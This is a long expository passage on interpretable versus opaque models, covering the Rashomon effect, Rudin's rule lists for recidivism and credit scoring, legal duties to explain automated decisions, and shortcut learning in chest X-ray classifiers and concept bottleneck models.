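Breiman noticed that a data set often allows many different models with nearly the same error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model in a collection F, the Rashomon set contains every model that comes within a small margin ε of the best:

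R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Breiman used the effect against statisticians who drew conclusions about nature from a formula that fitted well, since another formula might fit equally well and support a different conclusion. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, turns it against his own claim that accurate models have to be complex. Her reply, written more than two decades after his article, runs as follows:

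1. When outcomes are partly random, a model's measured error varies more from one sample to the next.
2. Very flexible models then generalise poorly, so the analyst has to choose from a simpler collection.
3. A larger share of the models in that collection perform about equally well.
4. Simple functions can come close to many complicated ones, so a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one.

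For example, a good model may be a polynomial of high degree. If all the functions within a large enough distance of it are also good, at least one of them will be a polynomial of lower degree.

The argument makes it likely, but does not prove, that a simple, accurate model exists for a given data set. It also applies only to noisy problems. Vision has little noise in this sense, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that huge neural networks work best there and in language. Breiman's figures fit this distinction. His random forest made far fewer errors than a single decision tree at recognising letters, but the two had nearly the same error rate at predicting diabetes.

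Even where a good simple model exists, someone has to find it. Breiman's trees came from CART, a program of 1984 that picks one split at a time and never searches for the best tree as a whole. Rudin blames the program, rather than trees in general, for their weak predictions. A newer program called CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

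With λ = 0.01, a rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking each one.

Rudin's experience suggests that a readable model may even help accuracy. She worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records going back to the 1880s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But power engineers could read a logistic regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data and redefine the problem, which improved the predictions much more.

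### Three rules against COMPAS

CORELS took less than a minute to find the following list in records from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

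Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions in the county, both for people who were rearrested and for those who were not.

The list's faults are easy to find. It predicts an arrest for every 20-year-old man with a clean record, then changes its prediction on his 21st birthday. It rates a woman with three prior offences as low-risk at 20, high-risk at 22 and low-risk again at 24. That pattern is hard to defend as a theory of crime, and a lawyer could challenge it in court without hiring a statistician.

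A points system avoids some of these jumps. One of Rudin's examples gives a point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being aged 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. The risk of arrest within three years is then

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

which comes to 27% for a score of 0, 50% for 1 and 88% for 3.

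Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a more direct numerical test in 2018. They used ProPublica's records of 7,214 Broward County defendants to measure how often each method correctly predicted whether someone would be arrested again within two years.

| Method | Inputs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Undisclosed | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | Age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
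| Nonlinear support vector machine | 7 | 65.2% |

The support vector machine is an opaque learner that can fit curved boundaries between the two groups. Its row matters most for Rudin's argument, since COMPAS would probably be readable if published. COMPAS's secret formula brought no gain in accuracy, and neither did the support vector machine's extra flexibility, at least with seven inputs. A flexible learner with much richer records might do better.

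None of these methods predicts well. Police rearrested about 45% of the defendants in the data set, so predicting no rearrests would be right 55% of the time. Matias Barenstein, an economist, found in 2019 that this baseline was too low because ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off only to people who were not rearrested, and so had kept too many who were. With the cut-off applied to everyone, the rearrest rate falls to about 36%, and predicting no rearrests would be right 64% of the time. COMPAS still ranks defendants better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.70, but its accuracy is so limited that replacing it with a readable model could not lose much.

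Because of the Rashomon effect, two equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same defendant. Two models that are each right about 66% of people are wrong about 34%, so they can disagree about as many as 68% of cases if their mistakes fall on different people. The choice between them therefore matters to the person being scored, and transparency at least lets that person see which rule the court chose.

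### Credit records and family histories

One of the first objections to Breiman came from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac. In a 2001 reply to Breiman's article, Hoadley wrote that every model he had fitted with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics performed equally well on test cases. A colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights did slightly worse than Hoadley's readable scorecard on the same data. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. Hoadley's account gives no error rates, however, and his employer sold scorecards.

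In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, released anonymised records of 10,459 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. It challenged researchers to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments and to explain the predictions. The organisers expected researchers to build opaque models and then explain them, but a team that included Rudin submitted a transparent model. It sorted the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as past delinquency and recent credit inquiries, calculated a risk score for each group, and combined the ten scores. The team reported that the model was as accurate as neural networks, and Rudin cites later experiments on FICO data with the same result.

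One of those 23 inputs, the "external risk estimate", weakens the claim that the model is transparent. It summarizes other risk measures and was calculated before the contestants received the data. A borrower could see how much the estimate counted against her, but not how it was calculated.

The Fragile Families Challenge tested a much larger set of inputs. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth, with nearly 13,000 variables per family. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organisers judged each entry on families they had held back, using

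R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. A score of 0 means that the entry did no better than predicting this average for everyone, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For comparison, the organisers fitted a regression with four inputs: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The best complex entries improved on it only slightly.

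This supports Rudin's view of noisy problems, but the teams may also have had too little data. They had about 2,100 families to learn from and roughly six times as many variables. Each extra weight adds error when records are scarce, as the earlier least-squares calculations showed. A bank with millions of customers therefore can't infer from this result how accurate a flexible learner could be on its own data.

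### Where opaque models predict better

Mortgage lenders have millions of records, and machine learning has brought measurable gains there. When Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on American mortgages, a random forest achieved an AUC of about 0.86, compared with about 0.85 for a standard logistic regression. On a large loan book, that difference can be worth a good deal of money. However, a logistic regression that divided income and other main inputs into bands recovered part of the gain, so some of the difference came from the standard regression's assumption of linear effects. The improved predictions were also less likely to lead to better terms for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others.

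A broader comparison comes from TabArena, a public leaderboard for models that predict from tables of data. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51, several of them about credit and none about crime. They rate models by Elo, a system borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is higher by D points, its expected share of wins against the other is

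1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning on about 91% of data sets. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the leaderboard also reports "improvability": how much lower, in per cent, the error of the best method on each data set is than the error of the model in question. For a question with two possible answers, the error is 1 − AUC.

*TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of the competing models, reproduces the full ranking as of October 2026. The explainable boosting machine in the table is a later version of the additive model from the pneumonia study.

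| Model | Readable? | Elo | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Largely | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

The formula implies that Kumo-Tabular should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 98% of data sets. For a readable model with an AUC of 0.80, an improvability of 20.6% would mean that the best method reaches 0.84. Boosted trees, which were the usual opaque choice until recently, gain much less over the readable model. The gap has grown since Erickson and colleagues launched the leaderboard in 2025, when the explainable boosting machine's improvability was 14.4%. Part of that increase is automatic, because the best of 99 entries will usually beat the best of a few dozen. The top-ranked model also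 changes quickly. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) gives a later ranking in which LimiX-2, a new version of another foundation model, is ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

The figures for the last three rows come from weighted combinations of many tuned versions, so the readable models may be harder to read than their names suggest. With default settings, the explainable boosting machine has an Elo of 1,192 and an improvability of 22.2%.

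These results are evidence against Rudin's claim that complex networks cannot improve predictions on noisy problems, but they don't refute it. Some of the 51 tasks, such as predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section or the properties of superconductors, concern physical measurements that may contain little randomness. An average over such varied tasks is weak evidence about the gap in credit scoring. Erickson and colleagues also tested models on each table as it stood, without creating better variables from it, which excludes the kind of improvement Rudin made with the power engineers. And they kept only data sets for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate, whereas a lender has to score next year's borrowers, whose circumstances may differ.

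Research on the foundation model TabPFN suggests why an opaque model can win even when the truth is simple. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, compared it with LASSO, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and so leaves a short, readable formula. TabPFN sometimes predicted better even though the data really followed the kind of formula that LASSO assumes. Its prediction approximates

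p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

Here D is the training data and π is one possible account of how the data arose. The formula averages the predictions of all these accounts, giving more weight to those that fit D better. LASSO has to choose one set of coefficients, and with few records it may choose the wrong ones. When many models predict about equally well (the Rashomon effect), Rudin would pick a simple one, while TabPFN in effect averages many plausible ones. Averaging can be more accurate, but it doesn't produce a model short enough to read.

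Using a readable model seems to sacrifice almost no accuracy when predicting rearrest from a short criminal record, a little on credit data of ordinary size, and more on many other tabular datasets. Anyone who wants to know the loss for a particular decision has to measure it, using a well-built readable model in the comparison rather than the simplest regression.

### A readable score is still not a causal one

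The three rules for rearrest are completely transparent, but they don't describe what makes people commit crimes. Rudin considers a causal model inappropriate for this task because, she says, past crimes help to predict future ones without causing them. A criminal record may itself lead to some crime, for instance by making it harder to find a job, but the rules cannot separate that effect from everything else that goes with a record.

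The records also depend on how often police make arrests. Suppose people in two districts commit crimes equally often, but police make an arrest for half the crimes in the first district and a quarter in the second. Someone aged 30 who has committed eight crimes will typically have four recorded offences if they live in the first district and two if they live in the second. The third rule predicts another arrest only for the person in the first district. Suppose also that 40% of people with such histories in each district commit one more crime within two years. Police will arrest 20% of them in the first district and 10% in the second. Testing the rules on new records would seem to confirm that people in the first district are more dangerous, because the same difference in policing affects both the records behind the predictions and the arrests used to test them.

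Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) applied a crime-forecasting algorithm to records of drug offences in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to poor, largely non-white districts where they already made most of their drug arrests, although health surveys suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

Like the pneumonia scores, these scores depend on earlier decisions. Courts can observe new arrests only among people they release, and banks can observe repayment only among people to whom they lend. A judge therefore can't use the scores to determine whether supervision would prevent a new arrest, nor can a bank use them to determine whether a lower interest rate would prevent a default.

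### Does any law require a transparent model?

Cristianini suggested that lawmakers might require explainable models in some domains even if they are less accurate. Rudin proposes a milder rule that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would let companies sell opaque models but require them to report how accurate readable ones are. That would give lawmakers and the public the clear account of the trade-off that Cristianini thinks a democratic decision needs.

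Rudin's stricter rule would be hard to enforce in lending, because a bank could nearly always justify its opaque model if an AUC of 0.86 counted as better than 0.85. She concedes that too broad a mandate might discourage companies from developing useful systems. None of the laws below goes as far as either author wants, although a French ruling comes close for one type of decision.

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council conditionally approved a law that allowed public authorities to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to their case. An authority therefore may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

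The ruling imposes a duty to explain, backed by a limit on which systems an authority can use, but it doesn't require readable models. An authority could satisfy the ban on self-revision by training a neural network, stopping it from learning further and approving the result. It would still have to explain each decision in detail, which Rudin's objections to post-hoc explanations suggest might be difficult. The ruling applies only to fully automated administrative decisions, so it doesn't cover private lenders or officials who merely consult a score.

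In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores even though the formula was secret, provided that they received written warnings about its limits and did not treat the score as decisive. A 2019 Idaho law on pretrial risk scores opens the data and records behind them to public inspection, gives defendants the right to see how their own scores were calculated, and stops companies from using trade secrecy to withhold this information. The law does not require the model to be simple, so a company could comply by publishing a network with millions of weights that no defendant could follow.

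The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. When Rudin wrote in 2018, it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate. The EU Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

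The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The word "actually" seems to exclude an explanation that imitates the result by other means. But the court held that giving her a complex formula, or describing every step of the calculation, would not be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the agency might tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

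The judgment therefore requires an explanation but not a transparent model. Full disclosure is insufficient if the person cannot understand it, and the judgment accepts the kind of counterfactual explanation that Rudin considers inadequate. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the court or the data-protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A lender with a short scorecard would find these requirements easier to meet.

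Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk AI system, as well as fully automated ones. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness and some that police use to assess the risk of reoffending. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet this requirement while using an opaque model, as long as it can explain what part the model played and what the decision was mainly based on.

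The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of these duties, but it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

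**American credit law.** Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a US lender that refuses an application must state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not disclose its model or explain how it combined the reasons, so this duty is the least demanding of those described here.

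The commentary describes ways to choose the reasons with a scorecard. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. If she has 40 points for payment history against an average of 55, and 20 for existing debt against an average of 30, payment history comes first because its shortfall is larger, and debt comes second. An opaque model has no such points, so the lender has to produce them with a post-hoc method such as SHAP, and different methods may rank the reasons differently.

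The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator in charge of these rules, warned in 2022 that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added in 2023 that a lender may not tick the closest reason on a sample form instead of giving the real one. If strictly applied, the 2022 warning would rule out some opaque models. But in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue less guidance in future, so the standing of such statements is doubtful. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on them, because it is in the statute and the regulation.

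A correct explanation of a low credit score may still be poor advice. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that several recent credit inquiries lowered her score. Avoiding new inquiries may raise the score, but it will not make her better able to repay the loan.

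## Chest X-rays: classifiers that read the hospital instead of the disease

Every input to a credit or court score has a name, such as age or number of prior offences, so a developer can at least try a short formula. An X-ray reaches a computer as a grid of brightness values. In the studies below, the grid is 224 by 224, or 50,176 values, and none of them means anything by itself because the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next. Radiologists can describe what they look for, such as a cloudy patch in the lung, but nobody has turned that description into reliable rules about pixels, so the correlational learner had no established explicit model to replace.

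### Learning from pixels and labels

To train an image classifier, a developer needs images and a label for each, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Training repeats three steps:

1. The network passes the pixels through many layers of small filters. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of these. The last layer returns a probability p of pneumonia.
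2. The training program compares p with the label. The penalty is −log p if the label is "pneumonia" and −log(1 − p) if it is not, so confident mistakes cost the most.
3. The program calculates how each weight in the filters affects the penalty, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

DenseNet-121, the network used in the next two studies, has about seven million weights. Developers usually start with weights already trained on ordinary photographs and continue training until performance on held-back images stops improving.

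Training gives weight to any pattern that helps predict the label, wherever it appears in the image, because nothing in the penalty is specific to lungs. A pattern that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the task is a shortcut.

### One network, three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both. The table gives the AUC on new patients.

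| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the researchers tested it on each hospital separately. The pooled test includes many comparisons between an ill patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at NIH, and a network can get these right by recognising the hospital. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A model that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

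Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have prevented this, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

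Training at a single hospital doesn't remove such clues. A network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai was taken in the emergency department or on the wards, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

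Some of the difference in disease rates came from the labels. Computer programs had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and the program for Mount Sinai counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The network may therefore have learned a difference in how the hospitals' cases were labelled, as well as a real difference between their patients.

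### How much accuracy a marker adds

An invented example shows how a difference in disease rates makes a marker useful. Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images. Pneumonia affects 36% of patients at A and 4% at B. At both hospitals, a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of the ill patients and 30% of the others. Technicians put a metal marker in every image at A and in none at B. For a sign that is either present or absent,

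AUC = ½ × (1 + share of ill patients with the sign − share of healthy patients with it)

A has 360 of the 400 ill patients and 640 of the 1,600 healthy ones. The metal marker's AUC for predicting the labels is therefore ½ × (1 + 0.9 − 0.4) = 0.75. The shadow, which is a sign of disease, has the same AUC, since ½ × (1 + 0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75.

| What the classifier uses | 36% ill at A, 4% at B | 20% ill at both |
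|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Marker | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Both, with weights learned from the unequal rates | 0.855 | 0.625 |
| Both, retrained on the equal rates | – | 0.750 |

The marker adds 0.105 to the AUC while the two hospitals' disease rates differ, and nothing once they are equal. When the rates are equal, a classifier that keeps its old weights does worse than one that never used the marker, because it ranks a patient at hospital A with clear lungs above a patient at hospital B with a shadow. That ranking was correct in the original data, where the first patient's risk was 14% and the second's was 10%.

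Zech and colleagues ran the same experiment on real images. They drew five samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
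| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The left-hand results are strong evidence that unequal rates inflate accuracy on familiar hospitals. The evidence of harm in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the margins of error around 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals even had the highest AUC in Indiana, perhaps because training on more varied images helped it recognize pneumonia. Its shortcut made 0.931 a misleading estimate of its AUC there, but the results don't show that the shortcut made it less accurate than the alternatives.

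### COVID-19 detectors with a near-perfect shortcut

In 2020 many researchers announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a data set of this kind. The positives came from a public collection of 408 images, taken mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the negatives from the 112,120 NIH images. They also assembled a seemingly safer data set from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital.

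Networks trained on either data set had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other data set, the AUC was 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a network trained on photographs, lost as much accuracy as the full network, so the full network's complexity did not explain the drop. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

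DeGrave and colleagues first looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left–right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Because a saliency map is poor evidence by itself, as the husky and flute examples showed, they used two further methods. First, they trained another kind of network to redraw negative images to look positive, and positive images to look negative. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

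Then they edited images by hand and measured how the detector's predictions changed. They first swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-negative and a COVID-positive image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%, a much larger change than swapping random patches of the same size produced. The probability for the positive image fell slightly, but the detector still classified it as positive. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appear in the positive images. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, but the probability stayed below 1%.

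These experiments show that the networks used the markers and the patient's position, but not how much of their accuracy depended on these cues. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the accuracy came from real signs of disease, because half of it disappeared on outside data and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both data sets. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex at a new hospital and exploit any difference in infection rates between men and women. A good result on outside data therefore does not prove that a network has learned to detect the disease.

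In Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, DeGrave described a similar case in which a network estimates that a patient is old and predicts a higher risk of COVID-19. He called such a shortcut "not wrong per se" but unexpected and not transparent. It resembles the blood marker that stood in for severity. A doctor who already knows the patient's age would count it twice by treating the network's prediction as independent evidence from the lungs.

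Better data can remove some shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, tested four collections of COVID-19 images with networks that were each built to detect one kind of difference. Sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the Spanish positives that DeGrave and colleagues used. Those images may have led to a shortcut only because DeGrave and colleagues combined them with another hospital's negatives, or the shortcut may have involved something other than sharpness or contrast.

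### Have newer systems escaped the problem?

Developers now use larger models than those in the two X-ray studies, but work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable models. It adds that the problem affects other diseases and other types of network, and that more data does not necessarily help. For example, pooling images from two hospitals gave Zech's network more data but also a stronger shortcut.

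*Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a July 2026 review of kidney imaging, reports that most studies still train and test models at one hospital and that performance often drops elsewhere. One MRI model did worse on scans from machines not made by General Electric. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a March 2026 review of ultrasound, also finds that testing across sites and devices remains limited. A new model may still have little outside testing. *FAD-YOLO*, which distinguishes two early forms of lung cancer on CT scans, was trained at one centre and tested on 300 outside images that came with no scanner details.

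A model's performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts, such as different patients or labels. None of these works examines large multimodal models, which process images and text together, so it remains open whether training on far more varied material has made those models less dependent on shortcuts.

### The price of removing a shortcut

If developers know which shortcut to remove, they can penalise a network for using it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on age, sex and race, which networks can infer from X-rays far better than radiologists can. They trained 3,456 models on images from a Boston hospital and tested them on images from that hospital and five other collections. Some training methods gave extra weight to the group with the worst results. Others trained a second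 network to guess the patient's group from the main network's features, and trained the main network to make that guess fail.

At the original hospital, removing the shortcut barely reduced the networks' overall performance. For an ordinary network detecting an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The corrected networks closed this gap and had a similar AUC. However, for the task of recognising a healthy X-ray, the fairer a model's error rates were, the more unevenly its predicted probabilities matched the true rates in different groups.

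The repair often failed at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. Overall accuracy carried over much better, since models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere too.

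A model can be fair at one hospital and become unfair at another. One model trained at Stanford was equally likely to declare ill men and ill women healthy there, but in Boston the rate of this error rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. No adjustment based on Stanford's data alone could have measured this difference in advance.

Choosing the model whose features revealed least about a patient's group worked better at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in error rates. But Yang and colleagues warn against removing all information about the group, because sex or age can be a cause of disease. Their results also concern patient characteristics, not hospital markers. DeGrave and colleagues pointed out a problem with removing information about the hospital. If every positive image comes from one source, a network prevented from distinguishing the sources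 cannot distinguish the diagnoses either. General methods for ignoring unstable features, such as invariant risk minimisation, had already given disappointing results on tabular data and standard image benchmarks.

### Making the network name what it sees

A different remedy forces the network to express its findings in medical terms before it gives a diagnosis. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the classifier into two parts:

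ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, is a deep network that turns the image x into scores ĉ for concepts chosen by people, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space". The second part, f, is a much smaller model that computes the diagnosis ŷ from those scores alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that score and get a new diagnosis, which isn't possible with an ordinary network because it has no concept scores to correct.

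Training requires images with labels for both the concepts and the diagnosis. In the independent version, developers train g to predict the concepts and f to predict the diagnosis from the true concepts, each separately. In the joint version, they train both parts together to minimise

error in the diagnosis + λ × total error in the concepts

so a small λ lets the program reshape the concepts when that improves the diagnosis.

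Koh and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images. The first was 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis. The second was 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the arthritis grade and the share of birds assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Arthritis grade | Bird species |
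|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck doesn't increase error on the knee X-rays. On the birds, the joint version's error rate is 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's. The network in the second row is a fairer comparison because it had the same concept labels to learn from, and the joint version's error rate is 3.7 points higher than that network's. Someone also has to record every concept for the training images, which adds expense. For chest X-rays, radiologists' reports can supply these labels. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) used 13 findings extracted from reports to predict whether an X-ray was normal.

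These tests favoured the method. Radiologists grade arthritis using the same features that served as concepts, and Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so the lists contained nearly everything the second part needed. The loss of accuracy is much larger when a list is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that, with only 22 bird attributes, an independent bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model with an additional channel for unnamed information reached 73.3%.

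### Information that leaks past the concepts

Critics object that the bottleneck lets through more than the named concepts. The scores are usually probabilities, not yes-or-no answers, and a probability can carry a hidden message. Suppose a network returns 0.91 for "bone spur" when the image contains a hospital's metal token and 0.90 when it doesn't. A radiologist would read both as "yes", but the second part of the model could learn to tell them apart. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

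I(y; ĉ | c)

Here c stands for the yes-or-no answers. This is the conditional mutual information from the study of hidden confounders, used to measure how much information the exact scores add to those answers.

Leakage can occur without deliberate design, even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that scores for irrelevant concepts still helped to predict the outcome, and that leakage grew as the researchers added more random concepts. Training the concept part first, before considering the final task, did not prevent leakage, and neither did two other remedies. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that leakage occurs because the scores preserve some of the structure of the original data.

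A model can also predict a concept accurately from the wrong part of the image. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps to show that a network may predict a concept well while using features that don't belong to it. A high score for "bone spur" may therefore come from a shortcut.

Developers can block leakage through the exact scores by passing only yes-or-no answers to the second part of the model, an approach described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). A shortcut may still influence those answers, and the diagnosis cannot use any information that the list of concepts leaves out.

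Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete lists are normal in practice and that some leakage is worth having. He considers leakage benign when the extra information supplies what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in a known place where a user can correct it. To encourage this, he adds a penalty for wrong predictions made after the program replaces every concept score with its true value. The model that scored 73.3% had 500 unnamed inputs alongside its 22 concepts, yet correcting its concepts still improved its predictions.

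For each species, he also listed the five inputs with the largest weights in this model and in the independent bottleneck. The two lists shared 4.3 entries on average, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without the new penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. By this field's usual measures, the leaky model uses the named concepts much as the strict one does.

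This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but a weaker one to the worry about hospitals. The gain of about 26 points came with 500 unnamed inputs, and inspecting the 22 named ones would not reveal what the others contain. The unnamed inputs may encode the shape of a tail when the model classifies birds, but they could just as well encode the metal token when it classifies chest X-rays. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the concern about shortcuts legitimate but argues that it applies to deep networks in general. He adds that a partial explanation is still useful and that a strict model with the same incomplete list of named inputs could explain no more. For a hospital choosing between the two, the strict model at least limits the ways a shortcut can affect the prediction.

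### Named findings are not causes

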